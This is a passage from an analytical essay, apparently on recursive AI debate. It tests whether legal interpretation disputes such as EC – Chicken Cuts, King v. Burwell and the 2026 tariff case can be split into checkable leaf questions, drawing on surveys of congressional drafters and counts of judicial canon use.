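The disadvantage is that a lot depends on whether the text is clear. In a 2016 article, *Fixing Statutory Interpretation*, Kavanaugh wrote that he treated a text as clear if he was roughly 65% sure of its meaning, while some of his colleagues seemed to require about 90%. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that "vehicle" in the by-law excludes bicycles, but the council's minutes show that the council wanted to ban bicycles. With a 65% threshold, the judge never considers the minutes and Bob wins. With a 90% threshold, the judge reads them and Alice probably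 wins. The debaters could agree on a 65% threshold beforehand, but Alice would still lose if the judge were 66% sure when the judge should have been 64% sure.

A judge who weighs everything together has no such cut-off, so a small mistake about the text matters less, but she loses the rule for combining her findings. *CILFIT* also shows that taking the questions in sequence doesn't necessarily reduce what the judge must read. If she must consider a provision's objectives and the surrounding law before calling it clear, the first question already includes most of the others.

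### Purpose as a premise

An argument from purpose has a fairly simple form. Alice might argue:

1. The purpose of the by-law is to keep people in the park safe.
2. Bicycles would make them less safe.
3. The word "vehicle" can include bicycles.
4. So "vehicle" in clause 2 should include them, unless there is a stronger reason against it.

The second and third steps make good leaf questions. Alice could support the second with accident figures from similar parks, and the third with examples of ordinary usage. The qualification in the last step requires weighing. But most disputes about purpose are about the first step.

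Alice can look for the purpose in an opening clause, in the title, or in the problem that led the council to act. If none of these settles it, she has to choose how generally to describe what the council wanted. It might have wanted to keep motor traffic out, to keep people safe, or to make the park enjoyable. A child's bicycle isn't motor traffic, and it poses a small risk to safety. It may make the park more enjoyable for the child but less enjoyable for people walking nearby. All three descriptions could be true at once, so a judge who checks them separately may accept each one and still not know which to use.

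Alice may also have inferred the purpose from the clause she wants to interpret. She might reason that clause 2 bans bicycles, and bicycles are quiet and clean, so the ban must be about safety, not noise or fumes. If she then says that "vehicle" should include bicycles because the ban is about safety, she has assumed her conclusion. Bob can expose this by asking her to establish the purpose without her reading of clause 2. If other clauses require dogs to be on leads and forbid ball games near the playground, she can cite them, and the judge can check them without deciding what "vehicle" means.

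But a purpose inferred from a clause can properly change how that clause is read. Clause 2 plainly keeps cars and lorries out, which is some evidence that the council cared about safety. Safety is a reason to let an ambulance in to treat an injured child. That exception leaves the evidence for the purpose intact, because the evidence is the ban on ordinary traffic. If Alice also used the purpose to let in ordinary traffic, she would lose the evidence she inferred it from.

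Sometimes the disputed clause is the only evidence of purpose. The purpose and the reading then depend on each other, and the judge may be no better able to choose between Alice's purpose and reading and Bob's than she was with the kick scooter.

### The chicken cuts dispute

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body's *European Communities* (2005), known as *EC – Chicken Cuts*, is a good test of whether judges who interpret a text as a whole can still check their reasons separately. The European Communities (now the European Union) had promised other WTO members a tariff of no more than 15.4% on meat that was "salted, in brine, dried or smoked". Brazil and Thailand sent frozen boneless chicken with a salt content of 1.2 to 3%. European customs offices generally accepted it as salted meat until 2002, when new rules required the salting to ensure long-term preservation. The chicken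 then counted as frozen poultry, which had a much higher tariff of €102.40 per 100 kilograms. The question was whether "salted" covers meat that contains salt, but not enough to preserve it.

A panel, the WTO's equivalent of a trial court, ruled for Brazil and Thailand. The European side appealed against its findings under every heading of the Vienna Convention that it had used:

| Heading | What the panel found | Result on appeal |
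|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | Meat is "salted" if salt has altered its character | Upheld |
| Context | The neighbouring words and customs notes do not require long-term preservation | Upheld, with some corrections |
| Purpose | The European test could make tariff promises less secure and predictable | Upheld |
| Later practice | European customs practice from 1996 to 2002 established that WTO members agreed on the meaning | Reversed |
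| Circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty | European law and customs practice confirm that the promise covers the chicken | Upheld, with some changes to the reasoning |

In the same case, the WTO Appellate Body also firmly warned against dividing interpretation. The European side complained that the panel had considered flavour, texture and preservation under "ordinary meaning", as "factual context", a step that the Vienna Convention does not contain. The Appellate Body answered that interpretation is "ultimately a holistic exercise that should not be mechanically subdivided into rigid components". The panel could have considered the same facts under "context" and reached the same result, so the warning was against letting a case depend on how its facts are labelled. A few pages later, the Appellate Body said that the question before it "can be subdivided" into whether "salted"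 includes meat that the salt has not preserved and whether the salt must preserve it.

The appeal also shows judges checking whether a mistake affects the conclusion. The panel had wrongly reported the European side as accepting that Parma ham may need some means of preservation besides salt. The WTO Appellate Body agreed that this was inaccurate, but found that the panel had already reached its conclusion on separate grounds. It also rejected the panel's view that "in brine" has nothing to do with preservation. This didn't help the European side either, because its argument required all the words in the list to refer only to preservation, and producers also dry and smoke meat for flavour.

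The level of generality matters in the argument about purpose. The European side argued that the panel should have considered the purpose of the specific tariff heading, which it said was preservation, but that was the point in dispute. At the other extreme, it accused the panel of reading tariff promises so as to expand trade, an aim that would favour the lower tariff in almost every case. The WTO Appellate Body found that the panel had relied on a purpose between these two, keeping negotiated tariff promises secure and predictable. It took this purpose from the opening statements of the WTO treaties and from its own earlier decisions, so the purpose didn't depend on the meaning of "salted". It also reasoned that "its object and purpose" in Article 31 refers to the treaty, so an interpreter should start with the purpose of the whole treaty and not consider that of a single provision in isolation.

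The next step was narrower and easier to check. Customs rules elsewhere use preservation as a test, for example for "provisionally preserved" vegetables, so the idea was reasonably clear. This chicken, however, was both salted and frozen. The European side said that only preservation by salt counted, but didn't explain how to separate the effect of the salt from that of the freezing. A judge in a debate could decide whether that explanation was missing without forming a view on the rest of the case.

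### What the reversal on practice proves

The WTO Appellate Body found several faults in the panel's use of later practice. The panel had relied on the practice of a single importer, even though the treaty had many parties. It had treated other members' failure to protest as agreement, without asking whether they knew about the practice or had reason to respond. It had also looked almost entirely at lightly salted chicken, although the tariff commitment covered all kinds of salted meat. Bob could have raised each of these as a separate objection, and a judge could have assessed it without deciding what "salted" meant in its context or what the treaty was for.

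Brazil and Thailand still won, which suggests that the findings were independent of each other. But two features of the case weaken this evidence.

The WTO Appellate Body held that the same customs records didn't prove an agreement among WTO members, but then used them to help confirm that members had not agreed on a preservation test when they concluded the treaty. If European customs offices weren't applying such a test between 1994 and 2002, it was hard to see how members could have agreed to it in the treaty. The International Law Commission allows this kind of use, because practice that fails the strict test in Article 31 can still be supplementary evidence under Article 32. In a debate, "Do these records prove that all the parties agreed?" and "Do these records make a preservation test less likely?" are different leaf questions, and the judge can answer no to the first and yes to the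 second. But a mistake in the records could make both answers wrong, so debaters shouldn't treat them as independent.

The reversal also didn't help the European side. The WTO Appellate Body had in effect started from the broad ordinary meaning of "salted" and asked whether any other evidence narrowed it. It said that a preservation test would need "clear evidence" that the parties had agreed to it. Under this rule, Brazil and Thailand only needed practice not to support the European reading. That was true whether practice supported them, as the panel thought, or didn't establish agreement either way, as the Appellate Body thought. The case therefore shows that judges can reject one supporting reason and keep the result, but not what they would have done if practice had clearly supported the European side.

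A debate might also have exposed a gap in the argument. To win, Brazil and Thailand needed more than a finding that the chicken fitted the heading for salted meat, because it might also have fitted the heading for frozen poultry. Under international customs rules, when goods seem to fit two headings, officials choose the more specific one or, if the other rules don't settle the matter, the one that comes last in numerical order. The World Customs Organization had told the panel that either heading could count as more specific, since one mentions poultry and the other mentions salting. Salted meat comes later, so the numerical rule would probably have favoured Brazil, which asked for a ruling on this point. The WTO Appellate Body considered it unnecessary to apply these rules when interpreting the heading, and went on to find a breach. In a debate, Bob could have objected that Alice's subclaims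 didn't settle the main claim, and she could have repaired her argument with the numerical rule, which takes almost no judgment to apply.

### Reaching a reading and justifying it

A purposivist can reply that the headings are only a way of presenting the decision. On this view, the judges considered everything together, reached a conclusion, and then sorted their reasons under the headings lawyers expect. The case offers some support for this, because the Appellate Body thought it made no difference which heading some of the facts fell under, and it moved the customs records to a different heading without changing the result.

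The judges may well have reached their decision this way, but people can often check a conclusion in a different way from how somebody reached it. An experienced accountant may notice at a glance that a company's accounts look wrong, and a junior colleague can then find the error by adding up the columns. Similarly, whether one importer's practice proves an agreement among all WTO members doesn't depend on how the judges formed their view about salted chicken. So a rule that tells judges to consider everything together doesn't by itself prevent somebody else from checking their reasons separately.

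A better reply for the purposivist is that Article 31 not only tells judges how to think but also defines the correct reading as the one best supported by all the evidence taken together. A judge could then check every finding in *Chicken Cuts* and still have to decide whether together they were enough to support the reading. The WTO Appellate Body didn't say how much weight it gave each finding, or whether Brazil and Thailand would still have won without the argument from purpose. So the rule for reaching a reading does limit how people can check it, because they can check each finding separately but not the judgement that combines them.

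That judgement was fairly easy in *Chicken Cuts*, because none of the headings clearly favoured the European side. It was harder in *Rainy Sky*, where the trial judge ruled for the buyers, a majority of the Court of Appeal for the bank, and the Supreme Court for the buyers. The Court of Appeal's majority thought that judges should depart from the more natural reading only if that reading led to an absurd result. The Supreme Court thought that business sense was enough to decide between two possible readings. Debaters could have agreed about every paragraph of the bank's promise, and about why buyers want such promises, without knowing which of these rules to apply. Debaters in an English contract case can now adopt the Supreme Court's rule in advance, but the judge still has to decide whether a second reading is possible and which reading makes better business sense.

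## King v. Burwell taken apart as a debate

*King v. Burwell*, a 2015 US Supreme Court case, is convenient for trying out recursive debate from start to finish. Chief Justice John Roberts, for the majority, and Justice Scalia, dissenting, answered each other point by point, so their opinions already contain most of what Alice and Bob would say. Most of the passages they argued over also come from a single statute.

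### "An Exchange established by the State"

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, often called Obamacare, combined three health insurance reforms. Insurers had to accept all customers and could not charge sick people more. Most people had to buy insurance or make a payment to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), unless insurance would cost them more than 8% of their income. People with household incomes between one and four times the federal poverty line got tax credits to help pay for insurance.

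People could buy this insurance on an exchange, a marketplace for comparing plans. Section 18031 required every state to set one up, and section 18041 required the federal health secretary to set up "such Exchange" in any state that didn't. By 2015, 16 states and the District of Columbia had their own exchanges, and the other 34 states had federal ones. But the tax credit formula in section 36B counts only insurance that people buy through "an Exchange established by the State under" section 18031. The IRS nevertheless gave credits for insurance bought on either kind of exchange.

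Four people in Virginia, which had a federal exchange, challenged the IRS because they didn't want to buy insurance. Without the credits, insurance would have cost them more than 8% of their income, and they would have been exempt from having to buy it. They lost by six votes to three. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, reported that if they had won, at least 6.4 million people would probably have lost their insurance almost immediately.

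### Eight arguments

Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Upholds Validity of Healthcare Tax Credit Regs* (2015) contains both opinions in full. Roberts admitted that the challengers' arguments from plain meaning were "strong", but he had four main arguments on the other side:

- The words "such Exchange" tell the secretary to set up the same exchange that the state should have set up. The two kinds are therefore equivalent, but they would differ greatly if only one of them came with billions of dollars in credits.
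- The Act defines a "qualified individual" partly as someone who lives in "the State that established the Exchange". Read naturally, this means that federal exchanges have no qualified individuals, yet every exchange must offer them plans. So the Act may not always use such phrases in their natural sense.
- Every exchange must provide a calculator that shows the price after tax credits, tell the public about the credits, and report on credits paid. These duties would make little sense on an exchange without credits.
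- The three reforms work only together. Washington State adopted just the rules for insurers in 1993. Healthy people waited until they were ill to buy insurance, premiums rose by 78% in three years, and 17 of the 19 insurers had left by 1999. Congress can't plausibly have wanted to repeat this "death spiral" in every state with a federal exchange.

Scalia agreed that judges must read the whole law. He thought the rest of it supported the challengers:

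- The health secretary is not a state, and the Act defines "State" as one of the fifty states or the District of Columbia.
- If federal exchanges count, the words "by the State" have no effect at all. Lawmakers often repeat themselves, as in "aid and abet", but they don't usually add words that do nothing.
- The phrase appears seven times in provisions connected with tax credits, while many other clauses just mention an "Exchange". A broad meaning would also make nonsense of some provisions, such as one that lets a state control the contracts of an exchange "established by the State".
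- The Act provides that a territory that sets up an exchange "shall be treated as a State" for certain purposes. Congress therefore knew how to equate two kinds of exchange, and it included no such clause for the secretary.

### The tree and its leaf questions

Let Alice defend the majority's conclusion and Bob the dissent's. In a recursive debate only Alice splits the claim, so she would have to deal with Bob's four arguments in her own split, as reasons that hers outweigh. The tree then looks like this:

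- Section 36B allows tax credits on federal exchanges.
  - Reasons for this (Roberts)
    - "Such Exchange": leaf 1
    - Qualified individuals: leaves 2 and 3
    - Duties that presuppose credits: leaves 4 and 5
    - Linked reforms: leaves 6 and 7
  - Reasons against it (Scalia)
    - Ordinary meaning: leaf 8
    - Redundant words: leaf 9
    - Repeated usage: leaves 10 and 11
    - Territories: leaf 12

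In the table, "alone" means the judge needs only the question and her knowledge of English. "With context" means she also needs passages or figures the debaters quote.

| | Leaf question | How the judge can answer | What Roberts and Scalia disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do the words "such Exchange" make a federal exchange equivalent to a state one? | With context | The answer |
| 2 | Read naturally, does the definition leave federal exchanges with no qualified individuals? | With context | Only its weight |
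| 3 | Does the Act presuppose that every exchange has qualified individuals? | With context | The answer |
| 4 | Do the duties about calculators, publicity and reports apply to federal exchanges? | With context | Only its weight |
| 5 | Would those duties make little sense on an exchange without credits? | With context | The answer |
| 6 | Without credits, would insurance markets in states with federal exchanges probably break down? | With context | Only its weight |
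| 7 | Is it implausible that Congress accepted that risk? | Depends on leaf 6 | The answer |
| 8 | In ordinary English, is an exchange that a federal official sets up "established by the State"? | Alone | Only its weight |
| 9 | If federal exchanges count, do the words "by the State" lose all effect in section 36B? | With context | Only its weight |
| 10 | Do several clauses repeat the phrase while others just mention an "Exchange"? | With context | Only its weight |
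| 11 | Does "established by the State" have one meaning throughout the Act? | Depends on leaf 3 | The answer |
| 12 | Does the Act equate territories with states for certain purposes, but not the secretary? | With context | Only its weight |

Of the twelve leaves, the judge can answer one on its own and nine with quoted context, while the other two depend on another leaf. Roberts and Scalia answered five leaves differently and disagreed only about the weight of the other seven.

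"Only its weight" covers leaves where the other side openly accepted the point (2, 4 and 8) and leaves where it just didn't contest it (6, 9, 10 and 12), which isn't quite the same as agreeing. For example, Scalia said that the predictions of market collapse would, "if true", show a flaw in the Act and not a different meaning. Roberts answered the argument about redundant words by saying that the canon isn't absolute and that this Act was badly drafted (it has three sections numbered 1563). He didn't reply to the clause on territories.

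The numbers also depend on how one draws the tree. This tree leaves out two of Roberts's arguments. He argued that the Act defines every exchange as one established "under section 18031", so federal exchanges must be too, and that Congress would hardly have hidden such an important limit deep in a formula. Scalia replied to the second argument that tax credits often work this way, and that the formula has to deal with people who move between states during the year. Splitting both arguments in the same way would add four leaves, two of them disputed, making seven disputed leaves out of sixteen.

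Mutual dependence causes little trouble here, though it looked like a serious problem in theory. Leaf 11 depends on leaf 3. If every exchange must have qualified individuals, the Act uses "State that established the Exchange" broadly in one place, while the phrase needs a narrow meaning in the clause about contracts. But leaf 3 doesn't depend on leaf 11, so the judge can answer leaf 3 first and then leaf 11.

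Leaf 7 is less straightforward. The judge can take a market collapse as given and ask whether Congress would have risked one. Scalia pointed out that the same Act created a long-term-care insurance programme with similar rules for insurers but neither of the other two reforms. Congress repealed that programme before it took effect because it couldn't have paid for itself. Roberts replied that the programme was comparatively minor. He also quoted Congress's finding in the Act that the duty to buy insurance was "essential" to effective insurance markets. The judge can compare these arguments without deciding what section 36B means. But Scalia also insisted that the only evidence of what Congress wanted was the terms of the law, which he thought plainly limited the credits. On that view, leaf 7 depends on the main claim.

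### Two combining rules, and the one Roberts came closest to

Suppose Alice asserts all four of Roberts's claims, and she and Bob want to agree on a rule for combining them. They might require all four to be true. One error then overturns her conclusion, so each claim needs a weight of 1. The sensitivity (how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn the main claim) is 4. If her conclusion is false and Bob picks a claim at random, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

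They might instead agree that any three of Alice's claims are enough. Her conclusion then fails only if at least two claims are wrong. A weight of ½ on each claim is sufficient, so the sensitivity falls to 2 and Bob's chance rises to at least one in two.

The choice can decide the case. Scalia asked what would stop a federal exchange's calculator from showing a customer that the tax credit is zero. If this persuades the judge to reject Roberts's third claim, Alice loses under the first rule and wins under the second, although the judge's view of the Act is the same under both.

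Neither opinion contains either rule. Roberts introduced the calculator and similar duties as "further" support, which suggests he did not need them, but he never said how many of his claims he needed. His argument is closer to a sequence. In *Justice Scalia's King v Burwell Dissent Degrades His Textualist "Brand"*, Dorf (2015) found it persuasive and set out its steps: the phrase read in isolation favours the challengers, but the rest of the Act makes it ambiguous. Roberts then used the linked reforms to choose between the two possible meanings.

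One could turn this into a rule on which Alice needs the fourth claim and, to show ambiguity, at least one of the first three. To overturn her conclusion, Bob must defeat either the fourth claim or all of the first three. The weights are 1 for the fourth and ⅓ for each of the others, so the sensitivity is again 2. If Alice needs two of the first three to show ambiguity, the sensitivity is 2.5, and if she needs all three, it is 4. Roberts's opinion doesn't settle how many of the three she needs.

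This is a problem for Li and colleagues' protocol, in which Bob relies on the structure of Alice's argument to pick subclaims. If Bob had studied Roberts's opinion, he could have a good idea of which claims were weak, but he couldn't tell how much the conclusion depended on each.

Scalia agreed with Roberts that purpose matters only if the text is ambiguous. But he held that the more unnatural a reading is, the stronger the contextual evidence for it must be, and that in this case almost nothing short of an express definition would be enough. He listed the arguments on both sides of what he called a "ledger" and concluded, "If that is all it takes to make something ambiguous, everything is ambiguous." The two disagreed about how much evidence makes a phrase ambiguous, and neither gave a way to measure it.

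Answers to the leaf questions could still refute Alice's conclusion, but they couldn't establish it to Bob's satisfaction. If the judge sided with Scalia on all five disputed leaves, Roberts would have no contextual evidence left. He conceded that the natural reading was against him, so he would then have had to rule for the challengers (setting aside the two arguments outside the tree). If she sided with Roberts on all five, the dispute would continue. Scalia argued that even if "such Exchange" made the two kinds of Exchange generally the same, the specific words of section 36B would prevail, and that duties which made little sense would show "only oddity, not ambiguity".

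### Following "qualified individuals" to the end

Suppose Bob chooses the argument about qualified individuals. Alice splits it into leaves 2 and 3. Bob accepts that the definition, read naturally, leaves federal exchanges with no qualified individuals, but disputes that the Act presupposes that these exchanges have any.

He uses Scalia's analogy of a university that reminds all its professors to consider graduate students' interests when setting office hours. Some professors teach only undergraduates, but they can ignore the reminder, so nobody would conclude that "graduate students" must include undergraduates. A federal exchange can ignore instructions about qualified individuals in the same way.

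Alice answers, as Roberts did in a footnote, that far too many instructions would then apply to nobody. It would be odd for Congress to write detailed rules about the customers of state exchanges and none about those of federal ones. The judge reads the definition and the requirement that an exchange "shall make available qualified health plans to qualified individuals". She has to decide whether the requirement presupposes that every exchange has qualified individuals.

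Alice probably has the better argument, because the reminder to professors concerns a side matter, while offering health plans is what an exchange is for. Bob can reply that other people may shop on an exchange too, so a federal exchange would still have customers. Reasonable judges could differ, but the question is narrow and the passages are short, which makes it about as good a leaf question as a legal dispute is likely to produce.

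If the judge sides with Alice, she wins the whole case under the rules of recursive debate. That seems to be more than the argument supports, since Roberts concluded from it only that the Act "may not always" use the phrase in its most natural sense, and Scalia noted that section 36B contains a separate phrase in a separate part of the Act. If the judge sides with Bob, Alice loses the case under the rule that requires all four claims, even though Roberts could still have relied on "such Exchange" and the linked reforms.

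If Bob attacks the claim he thinks weakest and loses, that is some evidence for Alice's other three. But it isn't evidence that the four together outweigh Scalia's arguments. Alice could add that as a fifth subclaim, but Bob would dispute it immediately. Nobody has a rule for splitting it, so the judge would have to weigh all eight arguments at once, as the Court had to.

Debate would have helped her in one respect. Adler and Cannon, in *King v. Burwell and the Triumph of Selective Contextualism*, criticised the majority for using context selectively. Roberts declined to discuss the other provisions that contain the phrase, such as the one about contracts, because they were "not at issue". Bob could quote those provisions in a debate, and the judge would at least have to consider whether her reading left them workable.

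### Tariffs and the power to "regulate"

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) has a similar pattern. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the President various powers to respond to foreign threats, including the power to "regulate" the "importation" of property. In 2025 President Trump relied on it to impose tariffs (taxes on imports) on goods from nearly every country. Six of the nine Justices held that the Act doesn't authorise tariffs.

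Roberts again wrote for the majority, and several of his claims would make good leaf questions. The Act lists nine verbs, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and the list doesn't mention tariffs or duties. The government couldn't name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Act also covers "importation or exportation", and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so part of the Act would be unconstitutional if "regulate" included taxing. A judge could check the wording behind this last claim by reading two short passages.

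The Court's official summary also lists five opposing arguments that the majority rejected. The majority disputed the substance of one, that tariffs fall on a scale between the powers to "compel" and to "prohibit". It objected to the other four mainly because they proved too little. For instance, it accepted that an appeals court had once read similar words in an earlier statute to support a tariff, but thought this single, expressly limited decision "cannot bear the weight placed on it".

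The six Justices also disagreed about how to combine their reasons, though they agreed on the findings and the result. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress before the executive can claim a power of great economic and political importance. The doctrine is a partial rule for combining reasons, because under it an ambiguous text counts against the President, but judges still have to decide what is clear. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports that they joined the part of Roberts's opinion about the text.

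The same type of argument appears in both cases but carried much more weight in the tariff case. In *King*, Scalia argued that Congress had expressly equated territories with states and would have done the same for the secretary if it had wanted to. Roberts didn't answer. In the tariff case, Roberts himself argued that Congress grants tariff powers expressly when it wants to, and he called its habit of dealing with regulation and taxation separately "strong evidence". The difference may be justified, since he could point to many tariff statutes and Scalia to a single clause. But a debater couldn't learn from either case how many such examples are enough before making the argument.

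### How these disputes reached the Court

Two cases can't show how often legal disputes depend on weighing, and these two are unlikely to be typical. Before the Supreme Court heard *King*, three lower courts had read the same phrase in three ways. A trial court in Virginia held that the Act clearly allowed the credits, the appeals court above it found the Act ambiguous and deferred to the IRS, and another appeals court, in Washington, held that the Act clearly ruled them out. According to Justia's *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Supreme Court took the case after the two appeals courts disagreed, although the Washington court later withdrew its ruling to reconsider it. In the tariff case, the federal appeals court was also divided. Four judges thought the Act at issue there authorised no tariffs at all, four thought it authorised the ones in dispute, and the court ruled only that it didn't authorise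 unlimited tariffs.

Neither dispute would probably have got this far if every lower court had thought a single clause settled it. Nobody in *King* argued about whether Virginia was a state, or what it meant to earn between one and four times the poverty line. The Act runs to about 900 pages, and officials and insurers apply most of them without going to court. The share of disagreements about weight is therefore likely to be higher in these two cases than in everyday legal questions, though we can't estimate from them how much higher.

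The opinions are also an imperfect substitute for a debate, where Bob could have made Alice answer the point about the territories. Judges choose which arguments to answer, so Roberts's silence on that point could mean that he accepted it, thought it trivial or had no good reply.

Still, people would most want help from recursive debate with difficult disputes. They can settle an easy question, such as whether the health secretary is a state, without having two AI systems argue about it.

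## What surveys of drafters and counts of judicial opinions show

Some legal scholars have surveyed the people who draft American statutes, and others have counted the arguments in hundreds of Supreme Court opinions. They did so because a few well-known cases can't show whether legislatures usually write the way canons assume, or how regularly judges apply canons. The surveys help show whether a debater's claims about usage and redundancy are likely to be true, and the counts help show whether judges have a combining rule.

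### What congressional drafters said

In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) reported on interviews with 137 congressional staff, mostly lawyers, who draft federal laws or supervise the drafting. They chose staff because members of Congress don't write the text. The staff worked for 26 committees and for the two nonpartisan offices that draft bills for the House and the Senate, and were split almost evenly between the parties and between the chambers. Over five months in 2011 and 2012, each answered the same 171 questions and could add comments.

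Gluck and Bressman asked about most canons twice, once by describing the idea in everyday words and once by name. This turned out to matter. For example, 85% didn't recognise *noscitur a sociis*, the canon that an unclear word in a list takes its meaning from its neighbours. But 71% said that the terms in a list always or often relate to one another, which is roughly what the canon assumes. The drafters' answers gave much less support to some of the other assumptions that judges make:

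| What judges assume | What the drafters said |
|---|---|
| The terms in a list relate to one another | 71% said always or often |
| A word has one meaning within a section | About 96% said this is the intention |
| A word has one meaning throughout a statute | More than 93% said this is the goal, but most doubted that it holds in practice |
| A word has one meaning across statutes on unrelated subjects | 9% said drafters always or often intend this |
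| No word is redundant | 45% said this is true only sometimes, and 18% said rarely |
| Drafters use words as dictionaries define them | More than 50% said drafters never or rarely use dictionaries |

The drafters knew the surplusage canon well (62% recognised it by name) but often ignored it on purpose. Some repeated themselves to make sure they covered everything they intended. Others added words because a senator, a lobbyist or a constituent wanted to see them in the bill. In one case, a bill covered "medical service providers", and the drafters added "hospitals" to satisfy an interested group, although hospitals were already included. Gluck and Bressman point out that a court that assumes "hospitals" must add something may infer that "medical service providers" doesn't include hospitals. The court would then exclude hospitals from any other section that mentions only "medical service providers",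 which is probably the opposite of what the drafters wanted.

Consistent usage fails for a different reason. Almost all the drafters wanted it, but they described the committees as "islands" that write different parts of the same statute with little contact. Congress increasingly passes large bills that combine the work of several committees, and 74% of the drafters thought such bills less likely to be internally consistent than bills on a single subject. Gluck and Bressman searched thirty years of Supreme Court opinions and found none that treated the division of work between committees as relevant to a statute's meaning. In the second part of the study, a 2014 article also called *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck reported that drafters repeatedly said staffing, organisation and procedure drive the details of drafting.

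These answers give Bob a new kind of evidence. When Alice claims that a word has the same meaning in two sections, he can ask whether the same committee wrote both, and a judge can check that without deciding what the word means in either. In the earlier example of three clauses that depend on each other, the judge needed a number for how much weight to give to reading "vehicle" the same way in two places. The survey doesn't supply that number, but it suggests the number should be high for two uses in one section, lower for sections by different committees, and close to zero for statutes on unrelated subjects.

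Some questions about what the drafters meant may have no answer. Of the drafters surveyed, 99% said that the need for consensus produces ambiguities in legislation, and 77% said that ambiguities arise because drafters don't know the best answer. If negotiators chose a vague word because they disagreed, they had no shared intention for Alice and Bob to argue about. Alice and Bob can still debate the separate leaf question of what the word would mean to a reader.

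The survey's 137 respondents were volunteers from a population of about 650 and may have been unusually interested in interpretation. They were older than a comparison group and had gone to higher-ranked law schools, though the data on this were incomplete. Such a sample makes it more striking that so many didn't know certain canons, but it may also mean that the survey overstates how well drafters in general know the others. The drafters were also describing their own work. Gluck and Bressman checked many of their comments against outside sources, but an answer such as "sometimes" doesn't show how many words in a typical statute are redundant. The question about lists was broader than the canon it was meant to test, because a more exact version felt like a law school exam to people in a trial run.

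### Comparing words across different statutes

The Supreme Court often interprets a statute by looking at other statutes, a practice scholars call the whole code rule. For example, a judge might interpret "vehicle" in a park by-law by looking at how a separate by-law on street markets uses the word. In *Cracking the Whole Code Rule*, Krishnakumar (2021) studied this practice in 532 statutory cases from the first twelve and a half Terms of the Roberts Court, which began when John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. She found that the Justices made five kinds of comparison, which rest on different justifications, but tended to write as if all five were the same.

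Most of the comparisons involved statutes with no explicit connection, and nearly a third involved statutes on unrelated subjects. Only 9% of Gluck and Bressman's drafters said that Congress usually intends consistency between unrelated statutes, so a large share of these comparisons rest on an assumption that few of those drafters held. Several also concerned phrases as general as "any" or "because of", the phrase at issue in *Bostock*. Krishnakumar thinks the meaning of such phrases probably depends on context, not on a universal rule of language.

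Not all textualists defend the practice. Scalia and Garner strongly recommended the presumption of consistent usage in their book, but were cautious about applying it to unrelated statutes. Krishnakumar would mostly limit comparisons to cases where Congress has made clear that one statute borrowed from another, or where a court has to reconcile two related statutes. Her first condition would make a good leaf question. If the market by-law says that "vehicle" has the same meaning as in the park by-law, Alice can quote that sentence; otherwise she has to explain why the comparison should count.

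### How regularly the Justices apply canons

Mendelson, in *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation* (2018), tracked more than thirty canons through the first ten years of the Roberts Court. In most opinions on a statute's meaning, the Justices considered at least one of these canons. But they declined to apply even the most widely used ones 20 to 30% of the time or more, often for reasons that were hard to anticipate. They applied some famous canons only about half the time, including the rule of lenity, which reads an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and the presumption that federal statutes don't override state law. Mendelson found the pattern worse in the many cases where the Justices considered several canons.

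A judge may refuse to apply a canon even when no other canon defeats it. If Bob claims that Alice's reading makes a word redundant, the judge may decide that the word still has some effect under her reading. The surplusage canon then doesn't apply, and the judge has answered a leaf question in Alice's favour. The reasons for refusal were also hard to anticipate, which matters more for recursive debate. The Justices may have had some consistent way of ranking canons, but Alice and Bob can't adopt it as their combining rule unless they know it before the debate starts. Mendelson also found that some long-established canons had almost disappeared from the opinions and that the Court had invented others. Debaters can't agree in advance how much weight to give a canon that no court has announced yet.

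Eskridge's estimate of twelve to fifteen conflicting canons in a difficult case is more dramatic but has less evidence behind it. His main illustration is *Sweet Home*, the dispute about harm to endangered animals. It is a fair test of Scalia and Garner's book because it was one of their favourite cases. But he didn't count the canons in a wider set of difficult cases, such as all those from some period. Impressions from well-known cases can be misleading. *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* says scholars had relied on "anecdote and speculation" in assuming that canons based on policy regularly decide cases.

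In 1950, long before these studies, the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that every canon has an opposite. According to Doerfler (2022), in *Late-Stage Textualism*, a generation of lawyers concluded from this that canons mostly hide choices judges have made for other reasons. Mendelson's finding that the Justices applied the most popular canons most of the time does not count against this view, because judges choose which canons to mention and have an obvious reason to mention those that support their conclusions. We would expect a high rate of application whether the canons guided the decisions or only served to justify decisions made for other reasons.

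### Would a vote among canons work?

Suppose Alice and Bob give every canon one vote because the canons have no ranking. Fifteen canons apply, and Alice claims that twelve support her reading. At least five of those twelve claims would have to be wrong to reverse the result, so a weight of ⅕ on each is enough, and the sensitivity is 12/5, or 2.4. If she claims only eight of the fifteen, a single error reverses the result, so each claim needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 8. If Alice's result is wrong, Bob's chance of picking a wrong subclaim at random is at least about 42% in the first case and 12.5% in the second.

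If Eskridge is right, difficult cases will often look more like the eight-to-seven split. A vote among canons would then work best when most canons favor one side, which is also when people least need a debate.

Giving every canon equal weight is also hard to defend. Eskridge and his co-authors classified 134 of the 187 canons on their list as substantive, meaning they reflect values judges take from the constitution, the common law or other statutes. The rule of lenity is one of these. A court that cares a lot about fair warning to defendants could reasonably let lenity outweigh three canons about grammar, and nothing in the statute's text would show that the court was wrong.

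The result of a vote would also depend on how someone counted the canons. Eskridge and his co-authors treated a canon and its exceptions as one canon, but someone else could list them separately. Scalia and Garner admitted that their 57 canons might be only a third of the valid ones. James Brudney classified 79% of the canons in an earlier version of the list that Eskridge used as substantive, while Eskridge's figure was 72%. *The Canon Wars* (2018) reviews two competing books on the canons, one by Scalia and Garner and the other by Eskridge. Two people who took their lists from different books could agree about every canon on both lists and still get different totals.

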